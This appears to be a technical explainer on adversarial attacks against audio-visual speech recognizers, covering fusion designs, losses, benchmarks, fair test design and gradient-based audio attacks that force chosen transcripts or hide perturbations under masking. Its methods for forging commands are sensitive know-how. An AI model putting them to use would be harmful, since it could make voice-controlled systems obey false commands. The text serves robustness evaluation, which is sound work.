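# Adversarial attacks on audio-visual speech recognition through sound or lip video

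## How a recognizer combines sound and lip movement

Audio-visual speech recognition automatically transcribes speech from two inputs, the sound and a video of the speaker's mouth. Each input is called a stream. Engineers add the video mainly because background noise degrades the sound but doesn't affect the view of the lips. An audio-visual speech recognizer, or fused recognizer, produces one transcript from both streams, while a lip-reading model uses only the video.

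Audio-visual speech recognizers, like other neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker who can alter the sound or the lip video adds a small, computed change, called a perturbation, that makes the transcript wrong or turns it into a sentence the attacker chose. The second stream might protect against this, just as a person who mishears a word can look at the speaker's lips. Whether it does depends on how the recognizer combines the two streams and how much speech it can recognize from each one alone.

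### From the recording to features

*Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading* (Oghbaie, Sabaghi and colleagues, 2021) gives the command "place blue at F 9 now" as an example from the GRID corpus. Suppose the clip lasts three seconds.

At the usual 16,000 samples per second, the sound in our three-second clip is a list of 48,000 numbers. Some audio encoders take that waveform directly. Others take a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band has at each moment. *Whisper-Flamingo* (Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues, 2024), which adds lip video to the sound-only recognizer Whisper, cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures 80 frequency bands in each. Our clip becomes about 300 columns of 80 values. The audio encoder, a neural network, turns these into a shorter sequence of feature vectors. The conversion to a spectrogram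 is differentiable, so an attacker can still trace how each sample of the waveform affects the transcript.

The video needs more preparation than the sound. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026), a benchmark of three fused recognizers on six datasets, runs a face detector on the frames, locates 68 landmarks on the face and cuts out a 96-by-96-pixel square around the mouth. Rouditchenko and colleagues also align the crop to an average face, convert it to greyscale and keep only the central 88 by 88 pixels at test time. A three-second clip at 25 frames per second then has 75 frames and 580,800 pixel values. A perturbation added to the full video has to survive face detection, alignment and cropping, while one computed on the finished crop skips these steps.

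A visual encoder has to capture movement as well as shape. *An Empirical Analysis of Deep Audio-Visual Models for Speech Recognition* (Walawalkar, He and Pillai, 2018) describes a single-word recognizer whose first layer slides a filter over five consecutive frames at a time. A 34-layer image network then compresses each frame to a vector, and a recurrent network, which carries information along the sequence, links the frames.

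### Where the streams meet

The simplest way to combine sound and lip movement is to concatenate their features. Walawalkar and colleagues divide the audio features into 29 windows, one for each video frame, and join the audio and video vectors for each moment. They pass the result through another recurrent network, which learns how the sound and lip movements relate.

Larger recognizers differ mostly in how early they combine the audio and video streams. In early fusion, a light encoder processes each stream, and one large shared Transformer takes the sum or concatenation of the encoders' outputs. AV-HuBERT, which appears in much of the recent literature, works this way. In late fusion, each stream has its own full Transformer, and the model merges their outputs near the end. Auto-AVSR, which is also often tested, uses late fusion.

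Whisper-Flamingo uses attention instead. Attention computes, for each position in the emerging transcript, a weighted average of the video features, with the largest weights on the frames most relevant to that position. The recognizer adds this average to the state x of the decoder, the part that writes the text:

x′ = x + tanh(α) · Attention(x, v)

Here v stands for the video features and α is a number learned in training. α starts at zero, so the video has no influence at first, and training increases that influence only as far as it reduces errors. Rouditchenko and colleagues compared the three designs on the same sound recognizer, with clean speech and with babble as loud as the speaker. They measured word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Sound alone gave 1.9% on clean speech and 12.6% in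 babble. Early fusion lowered these to 1.7% and 10.0%, and gated attention to 1.5% and 7.0%. Late fusion did worse than sound alone, at 2.1% and 16.5%. I would not conclude from this that late fusion is a poor design, because the gated version kept the sound recognizer frozen while the other two retrained all of it.

Papers can label the same fusion design differently, which matters when comparing attack results by fusion type. In the later paper *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025) classify the gated design as late fusion because its two encoders stay separate until the decoder. They also randomly blank out one stream during training, a technique called modality dropout.

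A recognizer can also combine sound and video by weighting scores. A separate, complete recognizer for each stream scores each candidate word, and the system adds the two scores with a weight w on the sound and 1 − w on the video. The right w depends on the noise, so a fixed value doesn't suit all conditions. *Improving Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Router-Gated Cross-Modal Feature Fusion* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar weight to features instead of final scores and adjusts it moment by moment. An auxiliary network predicts the lip features from the sound, and the system measures the similarity s between the predicted and actual features. The video's weight is proportional to tanh(1 − s), so a poor match gives the video more influence. In babble as loud as the speaker, this method reduced the WER of an AV-HuBERT model fine-tuned on clean speech from 35.92%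 to 21.40%.

The rule gives the video more weight when the sound and video don't match, whichever stream caused the mismatch, so a perturbation to the lip video could in principle increase that video's influence. This is an inference from the formula. Lim and colleagues corrupted only the sound and assumed clean, synchronized video.

### From features to words: the two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. An attacker adjusts the input instead of the network, usually with the same loss, so the form of the loss affects the attack.

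For a recognizer that picks one word from a fixed list, the loss is cross-entropy. The network gives each word a score, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is −log p(correct word). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the correct word has a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it has a probability of 0.1. An attacker who will accept any wrong word tries to increase this loss.

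Sentences are harder, because nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round the problem by counting every possibility. At each frame the network assigns a probability to every character and to an extra "blank" symbol. One symbol per frame makes an alignment, and to read an alignment you merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks. With three frames and "–" for the blank, five alignments read as "at": aat, att, at–, a–t and –at. The probability of an alignment π is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of the transcript y is the sum over all alignments that read as y:

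p(y) = Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t), and the loss is −log p(y)

Suppose the network gives (a, t, blank) the probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) in the first frame, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) in the second and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the third. The five alignments that spell "at" then have probabilities of 0.126, 0.168, 0.048, 0.126 and 0.063. They add up to 0.531, for a loss of 0.63, although no single alignment exceeds 0.168. Real clips have far too many alignments to list. The sentence "place blue at f nine now" has 24 characters with spaces, which can be aligned to 75 frames in about 5 × 10²⁸ ways. A step-by-step procedure that reuses partial sums computes the exact total with little computation. It also computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each input value moves the loss.

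Because the sum includes every alignment of a sentence, suppressing the most likely alignment of the correct sentence may not be enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker who wants a particular false sentence, however, doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur, because any alignment that reads as that sentence will do.

LipNet, an early sentence-level lip-reading model, maps mouth frames to characters with CTC. Whisper-Flamingo instead uses a sequence decoder, which predicts the transcript one token at a time, conditioning each token on the previous ones. Its loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies. Auto-AVSR combines CTC with such a decoder, so if an attack raises only one of the two losses, the other part of the system may still favor the correct words.

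### LRW, GRID and LRS3

LRW (Lip Reading in the Wild) contains clips from BBC television, each 29 frames (1.16 seconds) long and containing one of 500 target words. Each word has up to 1,000 clips, and the test set has 25,000 clips in total. Clips often include neighbouring words at the start or end. The task is classification, so papers report accuracy instead of WER.

GRID consists of six-word commands spoken by 34 people in a sound booth. Each contains a command word (4 options), colour (4), preposition (4), letter (25), digit (10) and adverb (4), in that order, which allows 64,000 sentences. A model trained on GRID can learn this pattern, and an attack that keeps to it has a small set of sentences to target.

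LRS3 contains continuous speech from TED and TEDx talks, with 408 hours for pretraining, 30 hours for training and validation, and 0.9 hours for testing. Published counts of the test utterances differ, with 1,452 in *LRS-VoxMM* (Kwak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) and 1,321 in Jain and Harte's evaluation, so a test report should state how many it used.

### Why lips carry less than sound

Many speech sounds look the same. P, b and m all begin with closed lips, but they differ in voicing and in whether air flows through the nose. A group of sounds that look alike is called a viseme. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) use a mapping with 21 visemes for English speech, in which "pat", "bat" and "mat" are the same sequence. D, t and n share another viseme, and k, g and the "ng" of "sing" share a third. Even perfect lipreading therefore leaves several candidate words, and the recognizer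 needs other information to choose among them. Context doesn't help with the letter in a GRID command, because "B" and "P" look alike and both are allowed.

People also find lip reading hard. On 2,189 isolated English words, Jain and Harte measured a WER of 83% for human lip readers, 65% for the large version of Auto-AVSR, and 96% for AV-HuBERT. Lip-reading models seem to rely heavily on knowing which words are common. Across four models, errors correlated more strongly with how rare a word was in the training text (0.35 on average) than with how hard people found it to lip-read (0.22). Jain and Harte also built a text-only guesser that received the first three speech sounds of each word and no video. It named 41% of the words. The guesser had an advantage because it received the correct sounds, which lips do not reveal so precisely. Still, its result shows that a little phonetic evidence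 can identify many words when the vocabulary limits the options.

Recognizers make different kinds of errors from sound than from video. For the GRID command "place blue in b 7 please", Jain and Harte report that AV-HuBERT produced "place blew and be 7 please" from sound and "but it's blue and pizzaval bees" from video. The transcript from sound has three wrong words out of six, a WER of 50%, but two of them, "blew" and "be", sound the same as the correct words. The transcript from video has a WER of 100%. A tester who attacks a recognizer on GRID should decide beforehand how letters and digits are to be spelled, or these errors will make the effect of the attack harder to measure.

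### Error rates in 2026

In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (June 2026), Lin, Petridis and colleagues tested five recognizers published between 2022 and 2025 on LRS3 and a new test set of YouTube speech. They matched the new set to LRS3 in clip length, speech rate, noise, head angle and the speakers' age, gender and skin tone. The figures are word error rates (WER) in percent.

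| Recognizer | LRS3: sound | LRS3: video | LRS3: both | Matched set: sound | Matched set: video | Matched set: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 2.0 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 23.6 | 65.1 | 23.5 |
| Auto-AVSR | 0.99 | 19.1 | 0.95 | 16.4 | 45.5 | 14.0 |
| USR | 1.2 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 21.0 | 57.9 | 21.5 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.85 | – | 0.86 | 16.6 | – | 18.6 |
| Llama-AVSR | 0.81 | 24.0 | 0.77 | 15.3 | 81.5 | 16.5 |

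On LRS3, video alone produces roughly 17 to 30 times as many errors as sound alone. Recognizers that combine the two have little room left to improve on this test, since the best have error rates under 1% on clean speech. The test set is also small, with less than an hour of video and, according to Kwak and colleagues, about 11,000 words, so the gap between Llama-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo is only about ten words. Every recognizer made many times more errors on the matched set. Errors in its machine-generated reference transcripts may explain part of the increase, though a manual check of one hour found only 2.3% of the words wrong. Auto-AVSR's lead on the matched set is also suspect because its training data came from the same pool of YouTube videos.

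A near-zero error rate before the attack is convenient for experiments, because the attack then causes almost every error that follows. It also means that these recognizers perform at their best on LRS3, and a clean stream may help them far less on other speech.

Video-only word error rates vary the most. For AV-HuBERT on LRS3, Kwak and colleagues measured 27.20%, while *AVSRBench* contains both 28.69% and 34.04%. Differences in training change them even more. According to *NAVIR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for robots, LipNet trained on GRID has an error rate of 4.8% on speakers from its training data and 11.4% on new ones. Auto-AVSR, which was not trained on GRID, has an error rate of 66.53% on GRID video in Jain and Harte's benchmark. The gap between video and sound is narrower on LRW. A baseline cited by Walawalkar and colleagues classified 82.46% of the words correctly from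 video, 95.78% from sound and 97.20% from both.

Video adds almost nothing to a fused transcript of clean LRS3 speech, but it helps when the sound is poor. On real-world conversations that Kwak and colleagues had degraded with loud noise, echo and a narrow frequency band, Llama-AVSR's WER fell from 64.41% with sound alone to 36.62% with both streams. The harm from poor video varies widely. When Jain and Harte switched from a frontal camera to a side view, Auto-AVSR's video-only WER rose from 64.88% to 92.50%, but its fused WER rose only from 11.59% to 11.87%. On GRID, however, adding the video doubled Llama-AVSR's WER from 42.26% to 84.14%. None of these tests involved an attacker, but they show that a fused recognizer does not always ignore a bad stream.

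Of the five recognizers in the table, only AV-HuBERT and USR are single models that accept sound, lip video, or both. For the other three, the "sound" and "both" columns come from separately trained models, so the difference between those columns does not measure the effect of removing the lip video from one recognizer.

### What makes a perturbation adversarial

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ is a perturbation computed to change the output. A budget ε limits the size of δ, usually by allowing no audio sample or pixel value to change by more than ε. The limit is meant to ensure that a person would notice little or nothing.

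Random noise of the same size does far less damage. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for input value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. An attacker sets each δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of gᵢ, so every term is positive and the loss rises by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel, so the change in loss averages zero and its typical size is ε·√(Σgᵢ²). If all n gradient values are equally large, the attacker's rise is √n times the typical random one, which is about 219 times for the 48,000 audio samples of our clip and 762 times for its 580,800 pixels. These ratios are upper limits because real gradients are uneven, and the calculation is only a rough approximation because real networks are not linear. The attacker's advantage still grows with the number of values they control, and a good score in babble or traffic noise is not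 evidence that a recognizer resists attack.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct transcript, and any resulting error counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a transcript the attacker chose, such as "place red at F 9 now", and fully succeeds only if the recognizer outputs exactly those words. Targeted attacks are usually harder, and a high WER does not show that they worked.

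Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and has to either estimate useful changes from the recognizer's outputs or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. The developers of AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Llama-AVSR have all published trained parameters, so a white-box attack is possible against any product that uses one of these models unchanged.

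## Setting up a fair test: attacker, budget and measure

Since several fused recognizers have public parameters, a white-box attack should be the default. A black-box result also depends on the attacker's substitute model, and a poor substitute makes any recognizer look robust. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that decides whether a person on screen is speaking. Using the model's own parameters, they cut its score from 100% to 65.2%. Perturbations of the same size computed on two close variants of the model barely changed the score.

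Such a result is weak evidence of how well a more determined outsider would do. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, tested attacks on models that recognize events such as a dog barking. A simple one-step attack fooled the model they computed it on up to 78.3% of the time, and seven other models 31.7% of the time on average. Stronger perturbations computed on seven models at once fooled the eighth every time.

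White-box attackers can differ in what they know about a model. Chen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows which output the model uses in operation from one who also knows the full training loss, which in their case involved two extra outputs. The same distinction applies to a recognizer that combines CTC with a sequence decoder, so a test report should state which loss the attacker used. If the system has a defense, the attacker should know about that too. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of test setups in a software package for adversarial testing, calls for attacks adapted to the defense.

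### Which stream, and where the attacker enters

Someone who uploads a video controls both the sound and video streams and can take as long as they like to prepare them, while someone playing a sound near another person's phone reaches only the microphone. A single-stream attack is therefore realistic, and it can be enough. In *SoundBreak* (2026), changing only the sound succeeded up to 96% of the time against models that take sound, video and text together. Those models answer questions about clips, so the figure doesn't carry over to transcription.

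How the perturbation reaches the recognizer matters as much as which stream it alters. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, assume the recognizer reads the attacker's sound file directly, with every sample value intact. When the sound is picked up by a microphone instead, echoes and background noise alter the perturbation. Armory's speech scenario approximates this by simulating an extra acoustic channel in which the sound arrives by several paths. Simulated echoes need not weaken an attack that takes them into account, although a real room is much harder to plan for. In Armory's baselines for the sound-only recognizer Deep Speech 2, an untargeted attack produced a WER of 46% over a single perfect channel and 96% when the attacker optimized for several channels.

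For video, the tester can add the perturbation to the full file, to the scene in front of the camera or to the cropped mouth frames. Perturbing the cropped frames is the most convenient option, but it also favors the attacker most, because a real attacker would need access to the inside of the system. A perturbation in the full file often has to survive compression as well as cropping. Armory lists an attack on a model that recognizes actions in video, which changed pixels by at most 0.015 of their range, about four grey levels out of 255, and reduced accuracy from 92% to zero. Compressing the attacked video raised accuracy to 23%, or to 81% when the attack was limited to about one grey level. A test on cropped frames can therefore give a fair upper estimate of the damage but a poor prediction of the effect of an uploaded video.

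The attacker's purpose determines what counts as success. Someone who wants to keep a video out of a text search needs only a bad transcript, while someone who wants a device to obey a false command needs the transcript to contain particular words. The tester has to define success before running the test.

### Why the budgets have no common unit

A 16-bit audio sample ranges from −32,768 to 32,767, while a greyscale pixel usually ranges from 0 to 255. An ε of 4 is therefore a visible or nearly visible change to a pixel but a tiny change to an audio sample.

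Audio papers often convert ε to decibels, which express a ratio between two sizes, a and b, as 20·log₁₀(a/b). The answer depends on the choice of b. Take ε = 256:

- Relative to full scale, the ratio is 256/32,768, or 1/128, which is −42.1 dB.
- Relative to a clip whose loudest sample is about 9,400, the ratio is about 1/36.7, which is −31.3 dB.

The perturbation is the same in both cases. Carlini and Wagner use the second convention. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) also uses it, and its smallest audio budget is the ε = 256 in this example.

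A third measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares average rather than peak size. Suppose the clip with a peak of 9,400 has a root-mean-square level of 1,000, an invented but plausible value for speech with pauses. An attack that moves every sample by the full 256 then has an SNR of 20·log₁₀(1,000/256), or about 12 dB. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) estimates that noise doesn't disturb comprehension above roughly 20 dB and that people can't hear it at roughly 30 to 40 dB. Reading "−31 dB" as an SNR of 31 dB would place this perturbation in the inaudible range, when it is too loud even for the 20 dB threshold. An attack that leaves many samples nearly unchanged would have a higher SNR at the same ε, so a report should give both figures, measured on the finished file.

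Decibel values for sound and video aren't comparable, even though a change of four grey levels out of 255 can be written as −36 dB. Audio samples swing around zero, so silence has no amplitude, whereas video of a blank grey wall has large pixel values but no movement. Listeners also notice a noise more in a pause than under a loud vowel, while viewers may notice a change that flickers between frames but miss it in a still image.

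Published budgets differ because sound and video have no common scale. Chen and colleagues wanted both changes to be imperceptible and set a budget for video numerically 1,000 times the one for sound. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, used the same number for both streams, 0.06 in one comparison. If sound runs from −1 to 1 and pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.06 lets each pixel change by 15 grey levels and each 16-bit sound sample by about 1,966 steps, a fifth of the peak of our example clip.

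At one setting, Chen and colleagues found that attacking only the sound reduced their detector's score from 100% to 99%, while attacking only the video reduced it to 77%. The video may be the weaker point in that model, but the result could also come from the 1,000-to-1 ratio. A claim that one stream is more vulnerable is therefore meaningful only for a stated pair of budgets.

### Three ways to choose the pair

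One option is to make the two perturbations equally noticeable. A tester plays people the original and the altered clip in random order, asks which one was altered, and raises ε until they answer correctly at a fixed rate, such as 75%. The tester sets the video budget the same way, with the sound off. In 100 trials, guessing gives 59 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time, so a small panel is enough to detect an obvious perturbation, but a lower score doesn't prove that nobody can notice it. This option best fits the usual idea of an adversarial example. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) includes being indistinguishable to human perception in its definition. However, the tests take time, and the thresholds depend on the headphones, the screen and how closely people pay attention.

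Another option is to choose budgets that do equal damage to the single-stream models, such as raising each to a WER of 50%. This needs no human subjects and is useful for studying fusion, since both streams are then similarly degraded. But equal damage can mean equal final error or equal added error, and the two give different budgets. If a sound-only model starts at 2% and a lip-reading model at 30%, reaching 50% adds 48 percentage points to the first and 20 to the second. Under either definition, the budgets also depend on the model, so two recognizers tested this way do not face the same attacker.

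Testing every combination of audio and pixel budgets avoids committing to one pair, and readers can look up the pair that matches the attacker they consider fair. With three budgets for each stream, the fused recognizer needs 16 runs: one without attack, three with only the sound attacked, three with only the video attacked and nine with both. Each of the two single-stream models needs four more, for a total of 24. This full grid is the best choice where computing time allows, preferably with a small perception test to mark which attacks people would notice. Ma and colleagues vary both budgets in this way but always attack both streams together, so we can't tell from their results how much each attack contributes.

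### The conditions to run

For any one pair of budgets, the basic design has eight cells.

| Condition | Fused recognizer | Sound-only model | Lip-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | run | run | run |
| Sound attacked | run | run | – |
| Video attacked | run | – | run |
| Both attacked | run, optimized jointly | – | – |

Tian and Xu used this layout for event recognition. Two of Armory's scenarios for other tasks show why it is more informative than testing the fused model alone. In one, a classifier combined radar and optical images of land, and a patch over 5% of either image reduced its accuracy from 58% to zero. Without a single-sensor model for comparison, we can't tell how fusion affected robustness. In the other, an object detector using only color images fell from a score of 0.48 to 0.24 under a medium-sized patch, while one that also had a clean depth image fell only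 from 0.58 to 0.56. This test used ten scenes and visible patches, so it is weak evidence about sensors and no evidence about speech, but its comparison does address whether adding a sensor helps.

The results table needs a row without an attack because a recognizer that ignores the sound is immune to every attack on the sound. In Tian and Xu's comparison, one defended model lost little accuracy when they attacked the sound, because it relied mostly on the video. That reliance also lowered its accuracy on clean clips. I would therefore distrust any average over attacks that leaves out clean performance.

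The matching single-stream model can be the same recognizer with one input blanked, as AV-HuBERT and USR allow, or a separate model of similar design trained on one stream. Blanking isolates what the second input contributes to that recognizer. A separate model is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to install a camera. The report should state which one it used, and every cell of the results table should use the same clips. Choosing only clips that one model already transcribes correctly biases the comparison, because it gives that model a clean error rate of zero.

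A fair test also optimizes the attack separately for each model. Olivier and Raj computed untargeted perturbations at 25 dB on one sound-only recognizer and tested them on others. Perturbations computed on a Transformer model gave a differently built recognizer a WER of 14%, against 5% without attack. Between two versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 that shared a pretrained encoder, the WER was 80%. So if a tester computes a perturbation on the sound-only model and reuses it on the fused one, a low error rate may mean that the clean video helped, or only that the perturbation didn't transfer to the fused model.

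Using the same number of optimization steps in every test is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks. Olivier and Raj found Transformer models harder to fool than older recurrent ones with one standard attack and easier with another. Ranking recognizers therefore requires at least two kinds of attack. A run with random noise of the same size as the attack is also worth adding and takes little compute. *SoundBreak* reports that speech recognition models responded mainly to the size of the distortion rather than the attack's objective.

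### Calculating recovery

Recovery condenses part of the grid into one number:

recovery = (E_single − E_fused) / (E_single − E_clean)

E_single is the WER under attack of the model that uses only the attacked stream. E_fused is the fused recognizer's WER when the attacker changes the same stream, with the attack optimized again. E_clean is the fused recognizer's WER without an attack. A recovery of 100% means the fused recognizer does as well under attack as it does without one. A recovery of 0% means it does no better than the attacked single-stream model, and a negative value means it does worse.

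In this invented example, only the sound is attacked. The sound-only model has a WER of 90% under attack, and the fused recognizer has a WER of 45% under attack and 1.5% without it. Recovery is (90 − 45)/(90 − 1.5), or 51%. Ignoring the sound would work better. If lip reading alone gives a WER of 30%, the same formula gives (90 − 30)/(90 − 1.5), or 68%. The fused recognizer had the same clean lip video but did worse because the attacked sound pulled it towards wrong words.

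In a second invented example, the attacker changes the video. Under attack, the lip-reading model's WER is 95% and the fused recognizer's is 4%. The fused recognizer's clean WER is again 1.5%. Recovery is (95 − 4)/(95 − 1.5), or 97%. High recovery is almost guaranteed here because clean sound carries much more information about the speech than lip video does. The attack still multiplies the fused recognizer's errors by 2.7. If a sound-only model has a WER of 2%, turning off the camera and using that model would halve those errors.

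The formula has another weakness for video. Lip-reading models make many errors even without an attack, and the formula counts those as errors the fused recognizer has repaired. Suppose a much weaker attack raises the lip-reading model's WER only from 30% to 33%, while the fused recognizer still goes from 1.5% to 4%. Recovery is 92%, but the attack added 3 points to the first model and 2.5 points to the second, so the clean sound offset only a sixth of the added damage. Recovery should therefore always be reported at several budgets and alongside all four error rates, including the single-stream model's clean WER.

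WER can also exceed 100% when a recognizer inserts words that nobody said. If a single-stream model inserts many such words, E_single becomes very large, and recovery can look good even if the fused transcript is useless. Listing insertions separately shows when this has happened.

### Errors, targets and meaning

Word error rate (WER) against the correct text measures how much the attack damaged the transcript, and WER against the target text measures how close the attacker came to the chosen sentence. Armory's *Measurement Overview* recommends both for targeted attacks, the first to judge the defense and the second to judge the attack. Neither reliably measures whether the meaning changed. If "he is a good person" becomes "he is a bad person", the WER against the correct text is only 20%, but the meaning is reversed. Conversely, Carlini and Wagner point out that turning "sentence" into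 "sentense" is of little use to an attacker, although it counts as a full word error.

A tester can measure meaning with natural language inference, in which a language model classifies the transcript as following from the correct text (entailment), contradicting it or doing neither. Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, argue that such scores suit the evaluation of generated text better than scores based on semantic similarity, which are vulnerable to changes in factual content. For example, "good person" and "bad person" can score as similar despite their opposite meanings. Istaiteh, Mdhaffar and Estève (2025), in *Beyond Similarity Scoring*, make a similar case for translation and extend the method to speech.

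Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* applies both kinds of measure to Deep Speech 2. The figures below come from attacks on 100 clips per setting. The attacks use PGD, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within the budget.

| SNR of the attack | Untargeted: WER against correct text | Random target: WER against correct text | Contradictory target: transcripts that contradict the correct text |
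|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 40 dB | 33% | 88% | 53% |
| 30 dB | 46% | 102% | 95% |
| 20 dB | 46% | 103% | 98% |

The targeted attack with random phrases caused about twice as many word errors as the untargeted attack, which aimed only to cause errors. A tester who had run only the untargeted attack would have underestimated the possible damage. But the targeted attack's word error rate (WER) of about 103% doesn't show whether the recognizer wrote the attacker's sentence, since unrelated nonsense would score about the same. Only the WER against the target sentence could show that, and it is missing.

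A WER can be impossible to interpret without its reference text. For a different targeted attack, the same baselines give WERs of 63%, 20% and 11% as iterations rise from 100 to 400, but don't specify the reference text. An 11% WER against the correct text would mean that the attack had almost completely failed, while the same figure against the target text would mean that it had almost completely succeeded. The second reading seems more likely, since extra iterations should help the attacker.

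The last column used targets that changed a few key words to reverse the meaning. Even without an attack, 5% of transcripts counted as contradictions because of errors by the recognizer or by the model judging its output, so 5% is the baseline for that column. The choice of measure also affects how well a defense appears to work. MP3 compression only lowered the WER of the 40 dB attack with random targets from 88% to 84%, but it lowered the share of contradictions at 40 dB from 53% to 34%. Someone who saw only the WERs would have dismissed compression, though the two experiments used different targets and software versions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

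Inference models suit statements better than GRID commands. It isn't obvious whether "place red at F 9 now" contradicts "place blue at F 9 now", but a robot that acted on the wrong one would make a mistake. For commands, I would count errors in the color, letter and digit separately. Partial success by chance is also more likely with GRID. Two random commands agree in at least three of the six positions about 8% of the time, and in at least four about 1% of the time. A test that accepts a WER of 50% or less against the target therefore has a higher chance rate than one that requires a WER below 50%.

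Finally, the overall WER should be total errors divided by total words, as Armory calculates it, not the average of each clip's WER. If a two-word clip is entirely wrong and an 18-word clip is entirely right, the average is 50%, but only 10% of the words are wrong.

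## Attacking the sound

### From one signed step to many

The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every audio sample once by the full budget, following the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, correct transcript))

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen sentence and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Here is one untargeted step with ε = 256 on five invented samples:

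| Original sample | Gradient | Change | New sample | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | +0.0004 | +256 | 1,456 | 0.102 |
| −350 | −0.0001 | −256 | −606 | 0.026 |
| 40 | −0.0009 | −256 | −216 | 0.230 |
| −2,100 | +0.0002 | +256 | −1,844 | 0.051 |
| 32,700 | +0.0003 | +67 | 32,767 | 0.020 |

The last sample rises by only 67 because a 16-bit file can't store anything above 32,767. Together the five changes should raise the loss by about 0.43.

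For speech, that linear estimate soon becomes inaccurate. Carlini and Wagner changed audio along the FGSM direction to try to make DeepSpeech, an early neural speech recognizer, output a chosen sentence. The loss dropped quickly at first, then levelled off before the recognizer produced the sentence. A single step could cause transcription errors but not put chosen words in the transcript.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If the total change exceeds the budget ε, the attack clips it back to ε. With a step size of 100, the first sample in the table would go from 1,200 to 1,300, then 1,400, then 1,456, the most the budget allows. If the third sample's gradient changed sign after the first step, the attack would start moving that sample in the opposite direction, which FGSM can't do. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes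 this procedure and usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Many recent papers also call an attack PGD when it replaces the signed step with an optimizer such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each value.

### Making the recognizer write a chosen sentence

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could make DeepSpeech write almost any sentence. DeepSpeech uses CTC, so their attack searches for a small perturbation δ that gives the target sentence t a low CTC loss. It minimizes

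‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping every sample's change below a limit. The constant c sets how much the target matters compared with quietness. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit and continues from the current perturbation, until it finds no further solution.

A targeted attack on DeepSpeech produced the exact target transcript every time, with ten random target sentences for each of 100 clips. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the speech's peak. Hiding speech from the recognizer was easier than forging a command. Removing speech from the transcript took a perturbation more than 45 dB below the original audio's peak, while getting classical music transcribed as a chosen sentence took one 20 dB below.

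CTC loss wastes some of the budget. If the transcript already reads "place red at F 9 no" and the target ends in "now", minimizing the loss still makes every earlier letter more certain. Carlini and Wagner's refined attack fixes one alignment and counts only the frames where another character beats the target character:

frame loss = max(best other score − target score, 0)

The paper prints the two scores in reverse order, which would penalize the target character for scoring highest, so anyone coding the attack from the formula should check the sign. The refined attack also gives each character its own constant c, because some characters are harder to produce. This attack reduced the average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB.

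The refined attack, however, was reliable only against greedy decoding, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search, which compares several candidate sentences, often produced a transcript close to the target but not identical to it. Tests should therefore use the same decoder as the recognizer does in operation.

### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, making them hard or impossible to hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to decide where a perturbation could go.

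One attack cuts the speech into short overlapping windows and finds the strong peaks in each window's spectrum. From these peaks it computes a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k, below which a listener shouldn't notice an added sound. The penalty is the average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0), where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. A perturbation at 46 dB contributes 6 if the threshold is 40 dB, and one at 25 dB contributes nothing if the threshold is 30 dB.

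Optimizing for the target sentence and the penalty together from the start didn't work well, so Qin and colleagues split the attack into two stages. They first used clipped signed steps to find a small perturbation that produced the sentence, then reshaped it to fit under the masking thresholds. During reshaping, the attack increases the penalty's weight while the recognizer still outputs the target sentence and decreases it when the recognizer doesn't. This second stage doesn't limit how much any one sample can change, so a report on a masking attack should include a listening test as well as any value of ε.

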